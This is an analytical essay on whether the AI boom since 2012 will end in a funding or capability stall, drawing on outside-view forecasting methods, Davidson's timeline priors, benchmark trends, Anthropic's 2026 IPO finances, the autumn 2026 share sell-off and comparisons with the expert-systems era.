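Armstrong and colleagues tested whether past patterns would still have held if history had gone differently. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which used the timing of earlier upheavals, such as the rise of farming and industry, to predict the next one, did badly. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal and had a late one, and either would have changed the dates. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, did much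 better. The researchers could not find a plausible way to break it in a world that kept its technological civilisation, except perhaps by removing the free market.

The timing of AI's winters looks more like Hanson's model. Even if AI research itself had gone the same way, the funding cuts might have come at other times without the Vietnam War or the disappointment of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The present boom might also have started years later without a large market for video games, because researchers in 2012 might not have had cheap graphics chips.

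Other parts of the pattern are more reliable. The combinatorial explosion and the limits of single-layer perceptrons are mathematical facts that researchers would have run into in any history. They would probably also have solved the easy problems first and underestimated the rest. So it is reasonable to expect more technical difficulties and some broken promises, but the check does not support forecasting that funding will collapse after a particular number of years.

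A weakness of the check is that it relies on the forecaster's sense of what could easily have happened, and historians disagree about that. Armstrong and colleagues present it as a new method that needs refining and is useful mainly for finding out where people disagree.

### Steady work and new insight

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that will reach its goal with enough effort and resources. Insight is needed when the goal depends on an idea that nobody has yet had. They think people can usually predict grind quite well, and they cite Moore's law, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly smooth trend. Insight is much harder to predict. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and nobody has ever had a sensible way to calculate how long a proof would take.

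They qualify the claim about grind by saying that managers estimate projects well when they are not directly involved in them. Writing a textbook is mostly grind, but Kahneman's team was wrong by a factor of about four when it estimated how long its own textbook would take.

AI's stalls involved both. Neural networks needed mainly insight after 1969 and mainly grind after 1990. An average of these waits describes neither, which is a good reason to distrust the six-year stall in the calculation above.

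Some evidence suggests that extrapolating steady trends works. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, based mainly on the continuing growth of computing. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. Of 531 judgments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which in one version gave him 102 out of 108.

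Extrapolation depends on the assumption that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and colleagues thought that few AI forecasts had made a convincing case for this. One exception, in their view, was the plan to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, since copying a brain does not require anyone to understand intelligence. For neural networks, the main disagreement is still whether steady work without new insight is enough, and the history of earlier methods does little to resolve it.

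### Davidson's alternative

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) took an outside view of AI without counting booms or winters. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort and computing power went into AI research each year, and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

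Davidson began by treating each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. With 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the Dartmouth researchers, using the same rule, would have calculated a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month, the ten-year figure is 99%.

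He therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting value. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, and *n* years have since failed, his preferred version of the model gives the following chance for the next year:

1 / (*N* + *n*)

His best guess for the chance of success in the first year was about 1/300. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance of success over the next 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

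In this model, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of achieving AGI by less than a fifth. Someone who always thought AGI would be hard learns little from the wait, because they already expected it to take a long time. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability much below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that it was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years. People who cite AI's long record of disappointment as a reason to expect a very long wait are giving that record too much weight.

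Davidson also defined trials by research inputs. Counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers had worked on AI as a trial raised his central estimate for 2036 to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems instead gave 15%. Both exceed the 4% from calendar-year trials because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly. Combining the approaches, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

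The versions based on inputs can account for funding stalls, since less money means fewer researchers and smaller systems, and so fewer trials each year. The effect is easiest to calculate in the calendar-year version. Even if a six-year stall were certain and removed six of the sixteen trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall only from 4.2% to 2.7%. Changing the first-year probability from 1/300 to 1/50, with no stall, would raise the chance from 4.2% to 12%.

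Davidson deliberately left out of the model how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far less capable than people. After the progress of the past five years, the same omission could make them too low. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson answers this type of objection by saying that the trials are only a device for producing a reasonable spread of dates, and that his results come from the inputs. The dispute then becomes how he chose those inputs.

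### The choice of reference class

Davidson chose the first-year probability by looking at several reference classes. Each leads to a different forecast, even when the rest of the calendar-year model stays the same.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
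| The same technologies, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |

Tom Davidson considered the class of ambitious technologies most relevant and listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Seventy-five years from the Dartmouth workshop is 2031. He acknowledged that the list is biased towards fields that succeeded, and tried to correct for this. He called all of these arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his model, also says that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the result.

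Forecasts of funding also depend on which past cases are counted. Two stalls in two booms give a 75% chance of another stall under Laplace's rule. If each method is counted separately, six episodes have ended, all in a stall of some kind, and the same rule gives 7/8, or 88%. *The Economist*'s estimates for breakthrough technologies in general imply a chance of about 50%. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can probably find a defensible set of past cases to support it.

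The outside view can also support optimism. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop implicitly used it. They had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and intelligence looked like another such problem, so they expected to make significant progress in a summer. They used their own past successes as the reference class, while Dreyfus used the field's recent disappointments. An observer in 1965 could not have determined from the method alone which choice was better.

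The term "outside view" has also become looser, as *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on LessWrong, points out. A remark that AI has "always" been overhyped sounds like an outside view, but nobody can check it unless the speaker says which cases they counted and what happened in each.

Forecasters can partly address this problem by choosing past cases that share the cause of the event they are forecasting. Companies and private investors, rather than a few government agencies, supply most of the money for the present AI boom. If the source of funding is what matters, the railway mania and the internet bubble, whose technologies outlasted the crash, are better comparisons than the government funding cuts of the 1970s.

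## The boom since 2012 measured against the pattern

The present boom clearly shows the first three phases of the four-phase pattern. Neural networks produced striking results from 2012, researchers and companies made very large promises, and the systems still make mistakes that nobody knows how to eliminate. It is less clear whether a stall has begun. By early December 2026 investors had been selling AI shares for two months, but the largest companies had hardly cut their construction plans, and the best systems were still improving quickly in September.

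### What the best systems could do by September 2026

No single test covers the whole boom, because a test that was hard in 2023 is often trivial by 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests. Epoch AI jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each system's ability, using systems that took several tests to link the easy tests to the hard ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these scores for leading systems.

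| System | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The yearly rates depend on the systems chosen. In Epoch AI's own trend, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The units are also arbitrary, so a system at 167 is not 11% better than one at 150 in any useful sense. Still, these numbers show no clear slowdown.

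FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

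The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Errors in the answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the score at launch may have been too low. But even if correct answers to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, it would have been only 47%.

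METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the system fails at it half the time. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by others are closer to four months.

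METR's figures have become less certain as the systems have improved. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. There is no published horizon for GPT-6 Astra. So two of these three measures can register little further improvement, and a real slowdown in late 2026 could go unnoticed for months. A flat line on either would not prove a slowdown, because a system can't score above 100%.

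### Promises

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists. He made the same kind of mistake as the people who saw the first machine translations. Software can find many abnormalities in scans, but a radiologist's job includes much more.

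Promises are larger now. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs for a first public sale of shares in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their own successors. On his reading, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Simon's forecasts of 1957 were about as bold, but he made them in a speech, where they carried no legal liability.

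### Revenue and spending

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors held notes and similar contracts that they could convert into shares, and the recorded value of what the company owed them rose with its valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue.

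According to Mowshowitz, third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Combined with the half-year total, these figures imply that revenue grew nearly 150% between the first and second quarters. Growth therefore slowed sharply, though 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

The figures for OpenAI are weaker evidence than Anthropic's filing. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which Axios published in September 2026, relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue was over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it overstates a year's sales when a company is growing, and it doesn't include costs. OpenAI's figures are not backed by audited accounts. Anthropic's filing is subject to US rules that require audited annual accounts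 for a share sale, but those rules allow unaudited figures for part of a year, and the filing's most impressive numbers cover only part of a year.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do most of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending, which includes chips and data centres, at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. The top of that range is slightly lower than it was in July because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, saying that outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

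These companies used to fund such spending from their profits. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, tracks their free cash flow, the money left from the business after capital spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still had money left. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), these four and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

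The boom therefore depends on whether a few very profitable companies can keep borrowing, and on what lenders charge them.

### What users have gained

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census Bureau surveys that used the same question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites these figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Other surveys give much higher numbers. Stanford's AI Index, for example, found that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one task. The Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, so its figure is a better guide to the whole economy.

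Profits from AI have lagged behind its use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as the year before, while the share of large firms deploying AI agents widely rose from 27% to 40%. Firms may need time to reorganise their work before they see a benefit, or the systems may be doing tasks that were never a large part of the firms' costs.

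The second explanation has a precedent. In his comparison of the two booms, Ted Senator points out that a medical expert system did little for doctors even when its diagnoses were good, because diagnosis takes up only a small part of a doctor's day (Senator 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). A flat 37% could reflect that kind of disappointment or the early stage of a slow but real change, and one repeated figure isn't enough to tell which.

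### The sell-off of autumn 2026

American technology shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for most of two months. On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell to about 20% below its record before closing about 17% below it, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Chip makers did much worse, with their main index down more than 43% since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

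Anthropic went public during this period and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers paid $83 a share. The price jumped to $111.50 when trading opened on 19 November, but six days later it was below $74.

Analysts disagree about the cause of the sell-off, and several of their explanations have nothing to do with whether AI works. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), blames higher interest rates, which make people doubt that the builders can keep financing themselves. Inflation and new tariffs also contributed. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the fall in early November with midterm elections in which American voters backed limits on data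 centres.

Other investors doubt the returns. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) quotes a fund manager who describes the market as "scratching its head" about how the spending will pay off. Love and Soper also found that growth was slowing in the older businesses that pay for it, such as Google's advertising and Amazon's online shop, partly because people were using AI products instead.

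Debt makes the boom more fragile. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips had borrowed heavily, and CNA reports that the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds had reached almost 18%. Lenders ask for that much only when they see a serious risk of not being repaid. The European Central Bank, quoted in Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*, worried about firms in the AI supply chain that own stakes in each other and have promised to buy from each other. In Anthropic's case, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers put $26 billion into the company alongside the public sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic will spend heavily on chips and computing from companies like these, so if one of them gets into trouble, Anthropic may lose a supplier and an investor at once.

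Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and took in about $105 billion more in November. That easily covers its operating loss of $693 million, but the company has also committed to nearly $900 billion of computing, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count. Its cash would cover about a quarter of that, and the rest has to come from customers or from new investors and lenders.

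Funding has not stalled yet. Share prices measure what investors expect, and far more money will go into AI in 2026 than in any earlier year. But a fall in share prices can lead to a funding stall, as Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) describes. Companies find it harder to raise money and postpone data centres, so their suppliers lose orders and invest less too. The article also reports the view of James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal* that a "mini-bubble" in data centres has already burst, and that nobody can yet tell whether the larger AI bubble will follow.

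AI shares had also fallen and recovered several times earlier in 2026 (Investing News Network, *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review*, 2026). The spring recovery took weeks. The autumn fall has lasted longer than the earlier ones and has more causes, so it deserves to be taken more seriously.

### Forecasts of a stall, and forecasts that were too slow

People have been predicting the end of this boom since at least 2018, the year of Chauvet's third peak of criticism.

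In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that the field might already be close to diminishing returns from making networks bigger. He wrote that the steady improvement with size was only an observation and could stop, as other trends in computing had. He also thought the measures that improved with size did not capture real comprehension. The essay's forecast about capability was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the index has risen by about 41 points since then.

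Marcus's second claim, that neural networks would need help from symbolic methods, has held up better. The strongest systems now write and run ordinary programs, and some check their mathematics with formal proof software. This combination is looser than the one he had in mind, since a neural network controls when the symbolic tool is used.

In a Twitter thread in early 2023, William Eden predicted an AI winter. He thought AI systems were too unreliable, would not get much better because the world could supply at most about a hundred times more computing power, and would not make much money. He estimated that a chatbot's answer cost three to five times as much as a web search, and search is a business where a 10% improvement in cost matters.

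His third reason looks weakest today, given Anthropic's revenue and how close it came to covering its costs. His first is still a reasonable complaint. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. METR's best-known figures are for the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, and few businesses would accept that failure rate. But the length of tasks that systems complete 80% of the time has been growing too. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length was doubling every 4.2 months.

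The reports of a plateau in late 2024 were more credible because they came from inside the industry. In November, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the next models at leading companies were improving less than expected. Ilya Sutskever, who helped design AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

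The reports seem to have been largely right about pre-training. But OpenAI had already released a first version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Other companies soon trained similar models, and the index rose faster after the reports than before. A forecaster who concluded from the plateau in pre-training that AI as a whole had plateaued would have been badly wrong. This resembles the overlap between expert systems and neural networks in 1988, except that in 2024 the replacement was ready within weeks and the same companies owned it.

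Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The specialists' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

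These cautious forecasters may have taken an outside view, judging AI by its record of disappointment. If so, this made them too cautious on this question. But recent systems have improved most on tests of mathematics and coding, and nobody has shown that the same forecasters underestimated progress in housework or driving.

The failure of the 2022 to 2024 stall forecasts doesn't show that such forecasts always fail, and it is weak evidence about whether a stall will come in 2027. At the historical rate of two stalls in 39 boom years, there was an 81% chance of getting through the four years after Marcus's essay without one.

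### The comparison with expert systems

Senator published his paper in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He treats large language models and expert systems as two ways of capturing human knowledge, and asks what usually happens to such techniques once people understand their limits. He leaves aside whether language models can reason or will stop producing made-up information.

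| | Expert systems in the 1980s | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | Specialists, through rules written by hand | Text on the internet, through training |
| Main weakness of the knowledge | Narrow and expensive to maintain | Unchecked, and hard for people to inspect |
| Yearly investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024 |
| Special hardware | Small numbers of machines, mostly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the richest companies in the world, used alongside ordinary computers |
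| Titles at the AAAI conference | 9 with the word "expert" in 1982 | 264 that name large language models in 2025 |

The two booms are similar in how people behaved. In both, researchers and investors were excited, companies hired scientists away from universities, and developers often started with the technology before looking for a problem. Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. That number needs care, because a program can work well without raising profits in the first months of a trial.

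The differences Senator identifies are mainly about scale, and some of his figures overstate it. Investment has grown 250-fold in nominal terms since 1985, but prices have almost tripled, so the real increase is roughly 85-fold. The conference has grown too, and 264 papers is less than a tenth of the roughly 3,000 it accepted in 2025. The hardware is a more important difference. Lisp machines lost to general-purpose computers from companies with far more customers, whereas Nvidia, which makes today's specialised chips, is one of the largest companies in the world. A cheaper rival could still hurt Nvidia, but AI developers would benefit from that, as they did in 1987.

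His counts of conference papers also show, though he does not point it out, that organisations were still reporting new expert systems in the middle of the second AI winter, years after investors and researchers had moved on. From 1989 a separate conference accepted only AI programs that organisations had put to use. The word "expert" appeared in 20% of its titles in 1989, 38% in 1991 and 22% in 1996, with large swings in between. By 1996 the word had disappeared from titles at the research conference. Use of a technology can therefore keep growing through a funding stall, so adoption figures will probably give a late warning of one.

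Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, as with expert systems, when funding dries up and researchers stop using the term AI. The second, which he calls realism, is a slow deflation after which the technique becomes one tool among others. The third is "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did after its own crash. He thinks and hopes that a gradual deflation is far more likely than the extremes, though he does not rule out that scaling up present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence.

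He gives no dates or probabilities, and he admits that hope plays a part. History gives his preference little support. The expert systems boom ended in disillusionment and the internet boom in explosion, and his paper has no example of a comparable boom that deflated gently. He also wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, which he says had made people more sceptical about scaling. The 17-point rise in the index since then is a reason to give more weight to his third ending than he did. The endings can also overlap, as when the internet changed the world and ruined many of its investors, much as Perez describes for railways.

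### Arguments about a coming slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as quoted in a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. His reason is the rising cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Much of the recent progress came from this stage. When it was 1% of the cost of a model, a company could do ten times as much of it for only 9% more money. Once it is half of the cost, doing ten times as much makes the whole model five and a half times as expensive. If each step of improvement needs a similar increase, progress has to slow when companies can no longer make these increases cheaply.

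Spending can't keep growing this fast either. If the four largest builders kept raising their capital spending by 84% a year, they would spend about $4.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly a seventh of the present American economy. Bank of America's highest estimate for 2027, $1.163 trillion according to LaC News24, already implies slower growth than in 2026. The bank expects even that increase to leave the companies about $163 billion short of cash.

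The boom also faces physical limits. Investing News Network describes a shortage of power for new data centres, which has made building slower and more expensive. Memory chips are also in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. A company can't relieve either shortage quickly, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. But engineers can reduce how much power and memory AI needs. When Google published a method in 2026 for running AI models with much less memory, investors sold memory-chip shares because they feared demand would fall.

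In an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, Yann LeCun said that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long held that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text alone can't teach it this. LeCun could be right even if language models keep improving at mathematics and programming for another decade. His claim is about their eventual limit, so their scores over the past three years neither confirm nor refute it, though they do show that the models have progressed further than many critics expected.

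Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) responds to people who expect progress to speed up dramatically as AI systems take over AI research. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is a good objection to Anthropic's plan to have AI systems take over that research, at least on its present schedule, but a much weaker argument for a stall, because progress can be steady without being explosive.

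However, customers are using what the companies build. In the third quarter, sales grew 48% at Microsoft's cloud-computing division and more than doubled at Google's, according to Love and Soper, and grew 39% at Amazon's, according to Finance.ua. In March, an analyst quoted by Investing News Network contrasted the current boom with the internet boom, when companies laid far more optical cable than anyone needed at the time. The cloud figures are imperfect evidence of demand, since some of the biggest customers are AI companies spending their investors' money. Part of the demand would disappear if investors stopped funding them.

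A cut in investment would also leave more behind than people may expect. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Halving their spending after 2026 would count as a severe winter under the definition used by the forecaster who gave one a 5% chance, but they would still spend around $365 billion a year, well above the 2024 level. The chips they had already bought would also keep working for several years. Researchers in the winter of the 1990s had no comparable resources.

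The arguments for slower growth after 2027 seem strong to me as a matter of arithmetic, because no company can multiply its costs indefinitely.

They do not imply a stall. At half the recent rate, the index would still gain about seven points a year, not far below its pace between GPT-4 and o1.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI work in 2026 because they were worried about what their systems might do and wanted better safeguards before continuing. The four-phase pattern does not include this reason for stopping. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic paused some of its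 riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

Sponsors in the 1970s and 1980s cut projects because of poor results, whereas these companies had the money to continue but stopped because their systems could do too much. Such a pause can look like a capability stall because the public sees no new model. The index would flatten even if a laboratory had a better system it had not released.

It is unclear how long such pauses could last. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also has strong reasons to use the $800 billion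 or more of computing it has on order.

A safety stop could still lead to a funding stall. Senator describes a scenario in which a disaster brings heavy regulation, and funding for both research and applications then disappears. Investors have already reacted to the milder possibility of a slowdown. AI and chip shares fell around the world when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, though chip shares recovered within about a week.

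### Signs of a funding stall and of a capability stall

Funding and capability did not move together in either of the earlier winters, so a forecaster needs separate signs for each. The thresholds below are judgments based on the figures for 2023 to 2026.

| What to watch | Sign of a funding stall | Sign of a capability stall |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | The four largest builders spend less in 2027 than the $720–740 billion planned for 2026; a fall by half would be a severe winter | None by itself |
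| Borrowing | AI companies cannot replace loans that fall due, or cancel computing they have ordered | None by itself |
| Jobs and attention | Hiring, conference attendance and student numbers fall for more than a year | None by itself |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None by itself | A gain of less than 5 points in a year, with no major model held back |
| Task horizons | None by itself | No doubling within a year, on a new set of tasks long enough to measure it |
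| Larger models | None by itself | Several companies use ten times the computing power and get little improvement on tests that still have room at the top |

By the start of December 2026, borrowing was the only row in the table that showed a clear warning, mainly for smaller companies such as CoreWeave. The table omits scores on saturated tests, as well as share prices, which move too easily.

The two kinds of stall could also happen far apart in time. Companies order chips and power long before they train a model with them, so a cut in spending in 2027 might not affect the best systems until 2028 or later. A capability stall would probably affect investment sooner, since investors can withdraw their money within days of a disappointing release.
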